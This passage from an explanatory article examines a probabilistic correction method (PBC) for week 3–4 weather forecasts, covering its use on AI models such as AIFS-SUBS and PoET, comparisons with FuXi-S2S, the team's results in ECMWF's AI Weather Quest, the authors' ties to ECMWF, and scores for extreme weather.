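In the April 2026 version of their paper, Guan and colleagues described the systematic errors of subseasonal models as predictable, but in the revised version they describe "a component" of them that way. The revised wording fits the method better. An MJO that fades too quickly in the model is a systematic error, but the error's effect on the forecast depends on where the MJO is when the forecast begins. PBC has no input for the MJO's position, so it can correct only the average effect.

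Ken Mahan, a *Boston Globe* meteorologist outside the team, called the work "a tremendous breakthrough in the accuracy of longer range forecasting", according to MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*. He also said it could give people more time to prepare for cold snaps and floods. Mahan was endorsing the published results and their possible uses, not testing them separately. The measured gains are real but too small to make week 4 forecasts dependable in the everyday sense.

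### Weeks 5 and 6

Several reports also extend the results beyond the period tested. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* has "up to 6 weeks in advance" in its headline, and in MIT News' *Is AI Coming for the Weather Channel's Jim Cantore?* (2026) Cohen describes the two-to-six-week period as an "impossible problem, until now". The tests of PBC cover only days 19 to 32, which is half of the two-to-six-week period (days 15 to 42).

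PBC could also be applied to weeks 5 and 6 if the forecasts and hindcasts extend that far. Its predecessor, ABC, improved temperature and precipitation forecasts for those weeks over the contiguous United States. But those were single-value forecasts, so they provide little evidence about the quality of PBC's probabilities.

The model's signal should keep weakening after week 4, while the skill lost to noise in estimating a correction stays about the same. With 20 years of data, this noise lowers the skill of each part of PBC by roughly 0.005 to 0.01. That loss is small compared with a week 3 temperature score of 0.13, but if the predictable part of the weather added only 0.01 in week 6, the loss could cancel the benefit. PBC might still improve greatly on the raw ensemble by removing bias and flattening its probabilities, without doing better than climatology.

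## Correcting forecasts made or already improved by AI

PBC needs only a model's past forecasts and a record of the weather that followed, so it can correct an AI model in the same way as a dynamical one. Guan and colleagues applied it to AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts with a neural network instead of physical equations, and to PoET, a network that corrects the members of ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. PBC greatly improved AIFS-SUBS and PoET's precipitation forecasts, but improved PoET's temperature forecasts only slightly. Each test covers only one year.

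### How AIFS-SUBS makes a forecast

ECMWF's dynamical ensemble gets its spread from small changes to the starting conditions and random changes to the physics during the run. AIFS-SUBS uses random numbers inside its network. Schloer and colleagues describe how the network takes the state of the atmosphere now and 24 hours earlier and predicts the change over the next 24 hours. Each member has its own random numbers, which enter all 16 layers of the network's central part, so members that start from the same weather drift apart.

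Training turns this arbitrary spread into a useful one. The network produces four members for each past date, and ECMWF trains it to minimize a score close to

average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two members

A lower score is better. Suppose the members give 6, 8, 10 and 12 °C and the outcome is 10 °C. Their average distance from the outcome is 2 °C and the average distance between two of them is 3.33 °C, so the score is 2 minus half of 3.33, or 0.33. Four identical members at 9 °C would score 1, and so would members at 0, 6, 12 and 18 °C, which are too far apart.

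With 24-hour steps, a forecast reaches the end of week 6 in 42 steps, instead of the 168 needed with 6-hour steps. But the network uses the weather at only one time of day, so it cannot represent the daily cycle of warming and cooling.

ECMWF trained the version that PBC corrected in two stages, first on single steps using ERA5 data for 1979 to 2006 and 2012 to 2024, and then on three-day runs. Training on longer runs did not improve the forecasts. The training therefore never measures the error on day 25 directly, and a bias too small to matter after three days can still become large after three weeks. PBC learns directly from the errors in weeks 3 and 4, so it can correct biases that remain even in a well-trained network.

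AIFS-SUBS has less bias than the dynamical model. In 2007 to 2011, the years ECMWF held back from training, its average errors were smaller for most variables, especially in the tropics. After Schloer and colleagues removed each model's average error, the two models had about the same skill from week 3 onward in most comparisons. AIFS-SUBS had its clearest advantage in the tropics, where it usefully predicted the MJO's cloud pattern for 33 days, compared with 25 for the dynamical model. PBC could not have produced that improvement, because it has no information about the MJO's position.

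### What one year of AIFS-SUBS forecasts can show

Guan and colleagues ran AIFS-SUBS with 100 members on every odd-numbered day in 2025 except the 31sts, producing 179 forecasts. For each forecast, they also made ten-member hindcasts for the previous 20 years. PBC improved the forecasts for all three variables in both weeks and raised the mean RPSS from 0.03 to about 0.06.

The baseline skill of 0.03 already includes a correction like ECMWF's routine one, because the team measured the members against thresholds from the model's own hindcasts. PBC's gain therefore can't come simply from removing a constant bias in millimeters or degrees. Some of it probably comes from flattening overconfident probabilities. Chance variation among 100 members lowers the skill of a forecast with no signal by 0.01, which is small for a good forecast but a third of the baseline here. Debias++ also measures the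 members against observed thresholds, which may restore some of the precipitation skill that the routine correction loses.

ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that it had started running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time. It said the model had markedly smaller systematic biases than the dynamical model and equal skill from week 2 to week 6. It also cautioned that one year of forecasts is not enough to assess the model fully, because the events behind much of its skill are rare.

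The same caution applies to the test of PBC. The 179 forecasts are mostly two days apart, so consecutive target weeks usually share five of their seven days, and the forecasts cover only about 52 separate weeks. A bootstrap can estimate how much the result depends on which of those weeks were in the test, but not how 2025 differed from other years.

The evidence that PBC helps is still stronger than the evidence that it doubles the score. Both forecasts cover the same weeks, so an unusually difficult month lowers both scores. Its effect partly cancels out in the difference between them but not in their ratio, which is unstable when the baseline score is as low as 0.03.

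PBC learned mainly from hindcasts for 2005 to 2024, and ECMWF had trained the forecasting network on 15 of those 20 years. This overlap is a weakness because a network may forecast weather from its training data better than new weather. PBC would then underestimate the errors in new forecasts and rely on them too heavily. The effect is probably small, because the network was trained on steps of one to three days, not on week 3 outcomes. Comparing the network's errors in 2007 to 2011, the years left out of its training, with its errors in the other 15 years would show whether the effect matters.

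The tested version also differs from the one ECMWF now runs. ECMWF trained the real-time version partly on its operational analyses, the estimates of current weather that its forecasts start from, while the tested version used only ERA5. The two may have different biases, so PBC would need hindcasts from the real-time version to correct it.

Those hindcasts would take little energy to produce, since a single AIFS-SUBS run uses about 200 times less energy than a run of the dynamical model, although on a much coarser grid. Schloer and colleagues suggest using the savings for real-time ensembles of about 1,000 members. But larger hindcast ensembles could help PBC more, because chance variation among ten members causes Persistence++ to give the model too little weight.

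### How PoET corrects an ensemble

*Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) introduced PoET, or "post-processing of ensembles with transformers", for forecasts up to four days ahead. PoET corrects each ensemble member individually, but the correction also depends on the rest of the ensemble.

The network first converts each member's weather maps into features, which are maps of patterns that proved useful in training. It then calculates how similar each member's features are to those of every other member and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average information from the whole ensemble, adds the result to the member's own features, and converts the updated features back into a corrected forecast. This weighting, called attention, lets the network treat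 a member with an unusual storm differently from one that agrees with most of the ensemble.

PoET applies attention inside a U-Net, a network that reduces maps to coarser grids and then returns them to the original grid. This lets the correction use local detail and patterns thousands of kilometers wide. Attention works with any number of members, so a network trained on 11-member hindcasts can correct a 51-member forecast. Unlike PBC, PoET outputs a full set of corrected weather maps.

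In the original tests, PoET improved the skill of temperature forecasts by about 20% but precipitation forecasts by only about 2%. A much simpler method, which shifts and stretches the ensemble members separately in each grid cell, improved temperature forecasts by nearly as much. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues infer that PoET had mostly reproduced that method's local, long-term correction.

For weeks 3 and 4, Guan and colleagues enlarged PoET to about 27 million parameters. They gave it weekly averages of all the variables in an international archive of subseasonal forecasts, along with 36 fixed maps of features such as terrain, soil and vegetation. They trained it on ten-member ECMWF hindcasts for 2004 to 2022 and used 2023 to choose between versions. One network predicted several variables together, but a separate network worked better for precipitation.

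Nineteen years contain only about 1,000 separate weeks. Each week provides thousands of grid cells, but neighboring cells share much of the same weather. So the network has plenty of examples of local errors but far fewer of how an unusual global pattern affects the forecast three weeks later.

### Ten members in training, a hundred in use

Training on small ensembles is a bigger problem at this range than it is for forecasts a few days ahead. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, works out the best linear correction for an idealized ensemble that is already reliable. The correction should multiply the ensemble average's departure from normal by

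*N* × signal variance / (*N* × signal variance + noise variance)

where *N* is the number of members. The signal is the predictable part of the weather, and the noise is the variation among members. If the signal has ten times the variance of the noise, as it might a day or two ahead, the factor is 0.99 for ten members and 0.999 for a hundred, so the difference hardly matters. If the signal has a tenth of the noise's variance, which is more like week 3, the factor is 0.50 for ten members and 0.91 for a hundred. A network that learned the first factor would discard almost half the usable signal of a 100-member forecast.

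Roberts also found that correction can make an ensemble's spread too large. The training score shown earlier rewards the right amount of spread only if the members are independent, and attention makes each corrected member depend on the others. A PoET network trained on nine-member ECMWF hindcasts with a score of this kind removed much of the temperature bias but made the ensemble's spread about 20% larger than its typical error. After Roberts removed the average bias from both sets, the corrected 100-member forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones.

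PBC corrected a different network, with a finer grid and possibly a different training score, so the 20% does not apply to it. But both networks learned from ensembles of about ten members and then corrected ensembles of about a hundred. PBC is poorly suited to repairing any resulting loss of signal, because Debias++ doesn't rescale forecasts and Persistence++ learns its weights mainly from hindcasts with the same small number of members.

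### What PBC adds to PoET

PBC improved PoET's forecasts for every variable in both weeks of the 2024 test, which had 104 target dates for week 3 and 107 for week 4. The table's last column is calculated from the published percentages, on the assumption that the larger percentage gain belongs to the week with the lower baseline.

| | PoET | Gain from PBC | PoET with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.03 to 0.04 | 68 to 98% | about 0.06 to 0.07 |
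| Sea level pressure | 0.08 to 0.10 | 15 to 23% | about 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Temperature | 0.16 to 0.19 | 5 to 7% | about 0.17 to 0.20 |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast between variables. PBC raised RPSS by roughly 0.03 for precipitation, a little under 0.02 for pressure and 0.01 for temperature.

PoET's temperature skill is about twice what debiased ECMWF scored over 2016 to 2024, but the two scores cover different years. The year 2024 was the warmest on record, so any forecast that favored warm temperatures had an unusually large advantage over a climatology based on the previous 20 years. The network may also account for much of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two scores.

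The network seems to have been unnecessary for precipitation. When the team compared 2024 scores to choose the forecasts for its competition entry, MicroDuet, PBC did better on ECMWF's own precipitation forecasts than on PoET's. For pressure, PBC did better on PoET's forecasts. A network can evidently improve a forecast and still make it a less useful starting point for PBC, perhaps because the network has removed some of the signal.

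### Why a simple correction can improve on a large network

Guan and colleagues also tested Debias++ and Persistence++ separately on PoET's forecasts. Debias++ alone improved the forecasts for all six combinations of variable and week. This is surprising at first, because PoET, which has 27 million parameters, had already learned to remove bias, and Debias++ only subtracts an average.

The team attributes the gain to correcting probabilities directly. PoET adjusts temperatures and rainfall amounts, and its usual training score adds up the squared probability error over every possible value. For temperature, a wide gap between two quintile thresholds counts more than a narrow one, and a region where temperature varies by 10 °C can count more than one where it varies by 1 °C. The RPSS instead uses four thresholds in each cell, however far apart they are. A network can therefore do well on PoET's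 usual training score and still have errors at the thresholds that determine the RPSS.

For example, suppose PoET's rain forecasts for a cell have the right average but too few very dry weeks. Its forecast chance of less than 5 mm might average 15%, when such weeks occur 20% of the time. Debias++ adds 5 percentage points to that chance, whatever the reason for the error. The network would have to find a rule for changing whole rainfall maps that fixes this cell without making others worse.

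Newer data may also have helped PBC. PoET's training data ended with 2022, and the team did not retrain it during the test, while PBC added the latest completed weeks every day. The component test doesn't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of fitting probabilities directly, but running Debias++ with PoET's cutoff would.

Persistence++ gave a still larger gain for precipitation. Guan and colleagues' explanation is that it uses recent observations, which PoET does not receive. For example, a dry spell in the weeks before the forecast can leave the soil dry, and Persistence++ can use the rainfall record as a rough sign of this. But as with ECMWF's forecasts, the test doesn't separate the effect of recent weather from that of rescaling the model's forecast. Refitting the regression without the two recent outcomes would separate them.

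A neural network can also use recent observations. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) corrected forecasts from a US dynamical model with a network that receives four weeks of past observations, including sea surface temperature and soil moisture. When both ensembles had four members, the corrected forecasts for 2021 to 2025 had 22% less error for precipitation and 26% less for temperature than the dynamical model's, averaged over weeks 1 to 4. They tested other parts of the design, mainly how the network generates its ensemble, so the share of the improvement due to recent observations is also unknown here.

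Averaging Debias++ and Persistence++ combined the strengths of both on PoET's forecasts, as it had on ECMWF's. Persistence++ needs only five weights for each cell and threshold, but these add up to about 580,000 across the globe for pressure at one lead time. PBC is therefore a large collection of simple local corrections. PoET shares its parameters across the map, which helps it learn broad patterns but makes it harder to fit each cell's peculiarities.

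### A network that outputs probabilities

Another way around PoET's mismatch is to train a network on the probabilities themselves. Mengist and Seo (2026), in *Improving Subseasonal to Seasonal Global 2-m Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, did this with a residual U-Net, a U-Net with shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. It takes 22 inputs from the average of ECMWF's ensemble and gives the chances of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal conditions. They trained it on hindcasts for 2000 to 2019 and tested it on 2020:

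| RPSS in 2020 | ECMWF | Residual U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, week 3 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Temperature, week 4 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Precipitation, week 3 | −0.004 | 0.035 |
| Precipitation, week 4 | −0.009 | 0.020 |

The gains of about 0.03 to 0.04 are similar to some of PBC's, but they don't show which method is better. Mengist and Seo used three bins instead of five, different observations and a single test year. Their week 3 also begins after 14 days, four days earlier than PBC's, which makes it easier to forecast.

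Their study suggests sea surface temperature as a possible addition to PBC's inputs. They shuffled one input at a time and measured how much skill the network lost. For temperature forecasts, sea surface temperature was among the most important inputs from week 3 onward, while air pressure and temperature near the ground mattered most in weeks 1 and 2. The ocean affects PBC's corrections only indirectly, through the model's forecast and recent weather over land.

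### The comparison with FuXi-S2S

Guan and colleagues compared FuXi-S2S forecasts with PBC-corrected ECMWF forecasts. They did not apply PBC to FuXi-S2S itself, so the result shows how good the corrected dynamical model is but not whether PBC can improve this AI model.

*A machine learning model that outperforms conventional global subseasonal forecast models* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) presents FuXi-S2S, which was trained on 72 years of daily ERA5 data. The model forecasts daily averages for 42 days and, like AIFS-SUBS, makes its ensemble by adding random variation inside the network. The amount of variation depends on the current weather, so some situations produce more spread than others.

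In tests on 2017 to 2021, FuXi-S2S's ensemble average was significantly better than ECMWF's for precipitation but not for temperature. FuXi-S2S also predicted the MJO usefully for 36 days, compared with 30 for ECMWF. The comparison of probabilities was less fair, because FuXi-S2S had 51 members and the ECMWF hindcasts had 11. In a forecast with no signal, chance variation lowers skill by 0.09 with 11 members and by 0.02 with 51. Unless the scores were adjusted for ensemble size, this difference accounts for some of FuXi-S2S's lead.

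Guan and colleagues used 51-member ECMWF forecasts for the same five years, and PBC reversed the ranking of ECMWF and FuXi-S2S. The corrected ECMWF forecasts had higher skill than FuXi-S2S in 99 to 100% of grid cells for temperature, 97 to 99% for precipitation and 96 to 100% for pressure. FuXi-S2S had a simpler correction, with thresholds taken from its own hindcasts for 2002 to 2016.

ECMWF's target weeks always began on Mondays and Fridays, while those of FuXi-S2S began on pairs of days that changed over the years, such as Tuesdays and Fridays in 2017 and Wednesdays and Saturdays in 2018. The team therefore could not subtract one model's score from the other's date by date, and instead calculated a separate confidence interval for each model. Subtracting the scores would have removed much of the effect of some weeks being easier to forecast than others.

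This makes the estimate of PBC's lead less precise but is unlikely to have created the lead. Except possibly at the start and end of the test period, every FuXi-S2S week shares at least five days with an ECMWF week, so both models were tested on nearly the same weather.

The unequal corrections matter more, because PBC might also raise the skill of FuXi-S2S, and the corrected AI model could then match or beat the corrected dynamical one. Schloer and colleagues analyzed 29 weeks of real-time forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the models they compared, FuXi-S2S had the highest average precipitation score in both forecast weeks, although AIFS-SUBS was better over all three variables.

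In *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, PBC's developers call probabilistic correction critical for getting the most skill from forecasts, and they name FuXi-S2S as a strong alternative to dynamical models. They could test PBC on FuXi-S2S with existing data. The public FuXi-S2S archive covers 15 years, fewer than PBC normally uses, but its hindcasts have 51 members, nearly five times as many as ECMWF's.

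## The real-time forecasting competition

The tests described so far all used past weather. In August 2025, ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a public competition in which teams forecast weeks 3 and 4 in real time. PBC's developers entered it as team MicroEnsemble. Their main entry, MicroDuet, led the competition in autumn 2025 and winter 2025/26, but the team is missing from ECMWF's list of top scorers for spring 2026.

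### How the competition works

Teams submit forecasts once a week, each dated to a Thursday, starting with 14 August 2025. For that first date, week 3 ran from Monday, 1 September to Sunday, 7 September, and week 4 was the week after. The variables, quintile bins, grid and score are the same as in Guan and colleagues' other tests, which followed the Quest's conventions.

According to ECMWF's leaderboard guide, scores appear on a public website on Fridays, once day 37 has passed. ECMWF also pools the scores over 13-week seasons. Each team can enter up to three models and is ranked by its best one. To appear in the season's ranking, a team must have submitted forecasts for every week so far, although ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) notes that teams can email forecasts they missed for technical reasons.

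By the end of the first year, according to ECMWF's newsletter, more than 45 teams from over 20 countries had taken part.

### Why this is stronger evidence than a test on past years

Choices the developers made by hand may have slightly inflated PBC's scores in the nine-year test. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good versions of a method on the same past years, and luck shifts each version's score by a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of the 20 will score about 0.009 too high, which is nearly as much as PBC's improvement over PoET's temperature forecasts. Teams in the Quest can still choose their models this way, but their forecasts are scored on weather that hasn't happened yet, so the luck doesn't carry over.

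The Quest also includes practical difficulties that a test on past years can leave out. In the nine-year test, a forecast issued on a Monday could use observations up to the day before. ERA5T, the preliminary version of ERA5, comes out after a delay of about five days, so a real-time forecast has to rely on older observations or another source. The effect on PBC is probably small, because recent weather usually has little weight in Persistence++.

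Another advantage is that rival teams prepare their own forecasts. When Guan and colleagues compared PBC with the AI model FuXi-S2S, they applied only a simple correction to FuXi-S2S. In the Quest, each team has a strong incentive to correct its own model as well as it can.

The winner among dozens of entries in a competition probably had some luck as well as skill, and a second season helps to separate the two. MicroDuet was already the favorite after winning in autumn 2025, so its winter result is a better test of its skill than its first win. But the two seasons together cover only half a year.

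### How the team assembled MicroDuet

MicroDuet combines PBC-corrected forecasts from ECMWF's dynamical ensemble with PBC-corrected forecasts from PoET, the neural network that adjusts the ensemble's members. For each variable and week, the team considered using only the first, using only the second, or averaging the two equally. It chose the option with the highest RPSS in 2024, and the choice was the same for weeks 3 and 4:

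| | PBC on ECMWF | PBC on PoET |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50% | 50% |
| Precipitation | 100% | none |
| Sea level pressure | none | 100% |

With only three options, luck had little influence on the choice. In the earlier example, picking the best of three equally good versions would inflate the 2024 score by about 0.004 but would not inflate the competition result. Finer weights might have done slightly better in 2024, but about 52 separate weeks are too few to tell whether a weight of 60% is better than 50%.

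The precipitation forecasts don't use PoET, so they directly test PBC on ECMWF's model in real time. The pressure results reflect both PoET and PBC, but the team's two other entries, Huracan and StillLearning, could help separate their contributions. ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble*, the competition's page about the team, describes Huracan as a PoET model, without mentioning PBC, and StillLearning as a correction of ECMWF's forecasts that uses the methods in the PBC paper. The difference between the pressure scores of Huracan and MicroDuet would therefore show roughly how much PBC added.

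### Autumn 2025

MicroDuet placed first for all three variables in both weeks. Guan and colleagues report that it outperformed 34 teams, which fits the total of 35 given in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025). It also beat three versions of ECMWF's AI model, as well as the corrected dynamical models of ECMWF and the national forecasting centers of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan.

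MicroDuet's lead was largest for precipitation, where it scored 0.06 to 0.07 and all six centers' models scored below zero. A combination of the six models was better than climatology, but MicroDuet was twice as skillful as the combination in week 3 and three times as skillful in week 4.

MicroDuet's precipitation score is close to the roughly 0.07 that PBC reached on ECMWF forecasts for 2016 to 2024. This suggests choices made with hindsight did not inflate the earlier result much, although rain may have been unusually easy or hard to predict that autumn.

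The centers' negative scores may make their models look worse than they are. In the nine-year test, the routine correction removed nearly all of the ECMWF model's precipitation skill. If it also reduced the skill of the other centers' forecasts, some of them might have beaten climatology without it.

### Winter 2025/26

MicroDuet placed first again in both weeks, this time among 37 teams. It was also the only entry to beat the six-center combination for all three variables. Guan and colleagues claim first place for each variable in autumn but not here, so another entry may have scored higher on at least one.

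An ECMWF news release describes the top of the leaderboard as close, with MicroEnsemble just ahead of LP, a team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China. LP came second in week 3 and third in week 4, and ECMWF's own AI team came third and fourth. Most other teams had no skill on average, and ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* lists only six besides MicroEnsemble that beat climatology.

The MicroEnsemble team writes in *AI Weather Quest*, a web page about its entry, that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF. That is much more than PBC's gain of 16 to 37% over the same baseline for temperature and pressure in the nine-year test. PoET probably accounts for some of the difference. If the team means the average over all three variables, ECMWF's negative precipitation score also makes the baseline lower and easier to double.

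### The significance test over 26 weeks

*The AI Weather Quest*, an ECMWF blog post (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), compared the best models of each type with ECMWF's dynamical model over the 26 weeks of both seasons. MicroDuet was significantly better than the dynamical model for all three variables in both forecast weeks, and Guan and colleagues report that no other submission achieved this. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid of AI and dynamical forecasts had few significant advantages over the dynamical model except for precipitation.

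Both papers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference in RPSS between the two forecasts for each week, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the weeks in which MicroDuet scored higher. If the differences in four weeks were +0.05, −0.01, +0.03 and +0.02, the ranks would be 4, 1, 3 and 2, and MicroDuet's total would be 9 out of a possible 10. Over 26 weeks, the highest possible total is 351. Two equally good forecasts would each get about half of that, and MicroDuet would need at least 253 for a significant difference in its favor in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

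Because the test uses ranks, one very large success can't decide the result. However, the test assumes that the weekly differences are independent. The target weeks don't overlap, but slow influences such as the ocean can still make one forecast more accurate for many weeks in a row. If the differences in consecutive weeks had a correlation of 0.3, the 26 weeks would contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. A result that just reached the 5% level would then occur by luck about 15% of the time. The block bootstrap in the nine-year test allows for this dependence, so that test is better evidence that PBC improves on debiased ECMWF over the long run.

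### Spring 2026 and after

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three top scorers that presented their methods after the March to May season: SBUHybrid, IgnisNeuralis42 and CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. MicroEnsemble was listed for both earlier seasons.

The list is not a full ranking and doesn't give MicroDuet's position. The Quest's advisory board had also warned in January that featuring the same teams repeatedly could become dull. But CMAandFDU had already presented in December, so a wish for variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MicroEnsemble probably did not win the spring season.

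Bad input data may be the reason. On the competition's page, the team reports that a problem with its data sources led StillLearning to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" in spring. The team describes MicroDuet as a combination of StillLearning and Huracan, and under "challenges" it refers readers to the answers for those two entries, though it does not state outright that MicroDuet was affected too.

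If the team still used the 2024 weights, the fault would have affected all of MicroDuet's precipitation forecasts and half of the input to its temperature forecasts. The pressure forecasts start from PoET's output, so they might not have been affected, depending on which data were faulty. The fault therefore very likely affected MicroDuet, but without its scores nobody can tell how much skill it lost or whether it would have won with good data.

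The revised paper leaves out the spring season. ECMWF had scheduled the release of all spring forecasts for 15 June 2026, after the final scores, and Guan and colleagues consulted some of the paper's sources on 10 July. Their statement that PBC forecasts "consistently outperform" the best alternatives in real time is based only on autumn and winter, the two seasons that MicroDuet won.

The summer results are less clear. ECMWF planned to present the latest seasonal rankings at its annual awards webinar on 24 September 2026, according to the event's official page, *AI Weather Quest* (2026). ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* announced presentations by CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, a European team. MicroEnsemble was evidently still among the leading teams, but the announcement does not identify the summer winner or the team with the best results over the year.

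One other entrant has claimed a first place. According to 中金在线's *“远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首，超长天气预测获国际认可* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese finance site, the Tianji model from the energy company Envision ranked first among nearly 20 teams in the "latest season", averaged over the three variables. The article appeared on 21 October, when summer was the latest complete season and ECMWF had scored only about five weeks of autumn. If the claim refers to summer, MicroDuet did not lead that season either.

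The autumn 2026 season has no final ranking yet. ECMWF's *MJO and TS forecasts. Bridge period SON2026* gives 20 August as the date of the season's second forecast. If the season again has 13 weeks, the last forecast was dated 5 November, and its scores are due on 11 December.

MicroDuet also faced more good rivals as the year went on. In an analysis for ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), Joshua Talib found that the number of models beating climatology grew mainly because new ones joined, while the number of established models that did so changed much less. Talib also noted especially high skill during recent heatwaves and the current ENSO event (ENSO is the cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific). A model's score can therefore rise between seasons without the model improving, so rankings within a season are more informative than comparisons between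 seasons.

### What it takes to run the method

MicroEnsemble declared these resources for its three entries:

| | StillLearning | Huracan | MicroDuet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | PBC on ECMWF | PoET | Combination |
| People supporting development | 6–10 | 1–5 | 6–10 |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 8–48 | 48–1,000 | 48–1,000 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | fewer than 4 | 64–256 | 64–256 |
| System | Small cluster | Cloud | Cloud |

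The processor numbers are the most that the team used for either development or forecasting, so they don't measure how much computing a weekly forecast takes. They still show that the neural network accounts for most of the computing. MicroDuet's precipitation forecasts need only PBC and ECMWF's ensemble, so a forecasting center could produce similar ones with a small cluster.

Some competitive methods need little code or computing time. LP told ECMWF that its precipitation method added fewer than 100 lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on a normal computer.

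PBC needs little computation partly because ECMWF has already done the most demanding step, running a large ensemble and 20 years of hindcasts. Anyone who uses PBC in real time depends on getting those data promptly. MicroEnsemble received ECMWF's forecasts late and had to prepare all its entries on weekends. No other team reported weekend work in ECMWF's questionnaire. Automatic downloads sometimes failed, apparently because ECMWF released the files later than scheduled. Huracan's biggest difficulty was processing terabytes of data in time.

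A national weather service with direct access to ECMWF's forecasts could avoid some of these problems. But any user could receive faulty data like those in the spring, and such data are a particular risk for a method that learns from its inputs. If a file has the wrong units or contains an old forecast, PBC will still produce probabilities that look normal. MicroEnsemble wants to make its system more robust to corrupt and missing data. Simple checks, such as comparing each new forecast with the usual range for the season, would catch the worst errors.

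The team also could not reproduce the data ECMWF uses for scoring. It had no access to the archive service that the official data comes from, and the versions it rebuilt from a public source always differed from it by "a significant margin". Other participants reported similar trouble.

Differences between the official thresholds and the team's versions affect PBC because it learns how often the weather has fallen below particular thresholds. Suppose the official threshold for the driest fifth of weeks is 6 mm in some grid cell, but the team's version is 5 mm. PBC would then estimate the chance of less than 5 mm, which is too low an estimate for the chance of less than 6 mm. MicroDuet won its two seasons even though such mismatches should have lowered its score.

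ECMWF is unlikely to adopt MicroDuet soon. In January 2026, its staff told the advisory board that current work focuses on extending ECMWF's own AI model to subseasonal forecasts and does not include correction methods like those in the competition. Other centers can use PBC because the team has published the code.

### Scoring and the authors' ties to ECMWF

Two of the PBC paper's 13 authors, Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer, work at ECMWF. Talib helps run the Quest and analyzes its results. Schloer leads the ECMWF team, which competes against MicroEnsemble. Both also wrote the blog post that reported MicroDuet's lead. Neither is among MicroEnsemble's ten listed members.

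Talib and Schloer both wrote code for the paper and reviewed its text. Talib also helped prepare data, and Schloer helped with the experiments and evaluation. The European Union's Destination Earth program funds both their work and the Quest. The authors declare no competing interests and disclose that five of them are Microsoft employees.

MicroEnsemble members have also sat on the Quest's advisory board. Jonathan Weyn, the team's leader, was a member in January 2026. Soukayna Mouatadid attended in August, as did Bo Lu of the rival team CMAandFDU. The minutes of these meetings cover matters such as awards, new variables and rules for missed forecasts, but not the scores of individual entries.

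These ties matter less because the Quest uses a fixed formula, rather than judges, to compare each forecast with ERA5T. ECMWF does the scoring internally, but it publishes the scripts and, after each season, all the forecasts, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. Their results may not match the official scores exactly, because teams had trouble reproducing the scoring data, but a large error in MicroDuet's favor should be easy to find. From the competition's second year, ECMWF plans to release forecasts as soon as the submission window closes, which will let anyone confirm that they were made before the weather they predict.

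The advisory board asked ECMWF to warn readers that no single measure fully describes a model's performance. For example, a global average does not show whether MicroDuet is useful in a particular country. ECMWF will add regional scores in the second year, which should show whether a few regions account for most of MicroDuet's lead.

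## Extreme weather and floods

Emergency planners care most about rare, dangerous weeks, which have little influence on a score averaged over all weather. Guan and colleagues therefore retrained PBC to forecast the highest and lowest twentieth of outcomes, and tested its rain forecasts on past floods. PBC did better than ECMWF's routine correction in both tests. The size of the improvement for floods is uncertain because that test includes only weeks in which a flood began.

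### Scoring a one-in-twenty event

The team divided past weather into 20 bins instead of five, so each bin contains 5% of past outcomes. A week of extreme heat is one in the top bin, and a week of extreme cold is one in the bottom bin. Each grid cell averages two or three weeks of each kind per year, so most of these extremes are not disasters.

The Brier score is the squared error at one threshold, [*F*(*k*) − *O*(*k*)]², which is a single term of the RPS. The Brier skill score (BSS) pools these errors in the same way as the RPSS:

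BSS = 1 − (sum of the forecast's Brier scores) / (sum of climatology's Brier scores)

Climatology here always gives the extreme a 5% chance. A forecast that gives it a 20% chance scores as follows:

| | Extreme occurs | Extreme does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Climatology, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Suppose a forecast covers 20 weeks, giving very heavy rain a 20% chance in four of them and a 1.25% chance in the other 16, and such rain falls once. If it falls in one of the 20% weeks, the forecast's scores total 0.76 and climatology's total 0.95, so the skill is 0.20. If it falls in one of the other weeks, the skill is −0.20. When the probabilities are right, the first case is four times as likely as the second, and the long-run skill is about 0.12.

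The same information yields less skill for a rare event than for a common one. For example, if the predictable part of a normally distributed variable has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, the best possible skill is 0.057 for forecasting whether a week will be above the median, 0.046 for the top fifth, and 0.023 for the top twentieth.

A correction also has less information to learn from when the events are extreme. The shortest Debias++ window covers about 100 separate weeks, and only about five of them are extreme. When the true chance of an extreme is 5%, an 11-member hindcast will have no extreme member 57% of the time. Persistence++ gets little information from recent weather at the top threshold, because a week warmer than 94% of past weeks counts the same as a freezing one.

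The thresholds are also less certain. Only five of the 100 past values lie above the highest threshold, and the weeks they cover overlap so much that a single storm can account for four of the five.

### Results for 2016 to 2024

In week 3, debiased ECMWF had a BSS of 0.07 for extreme heat and 0.05 for extremely high pressure. PBC raised these scores by 51% and 39%, to about 0.11 and 0.07. Lapointe reports that PBC also significantly improved week 3 forecasts of extreme precipitation.

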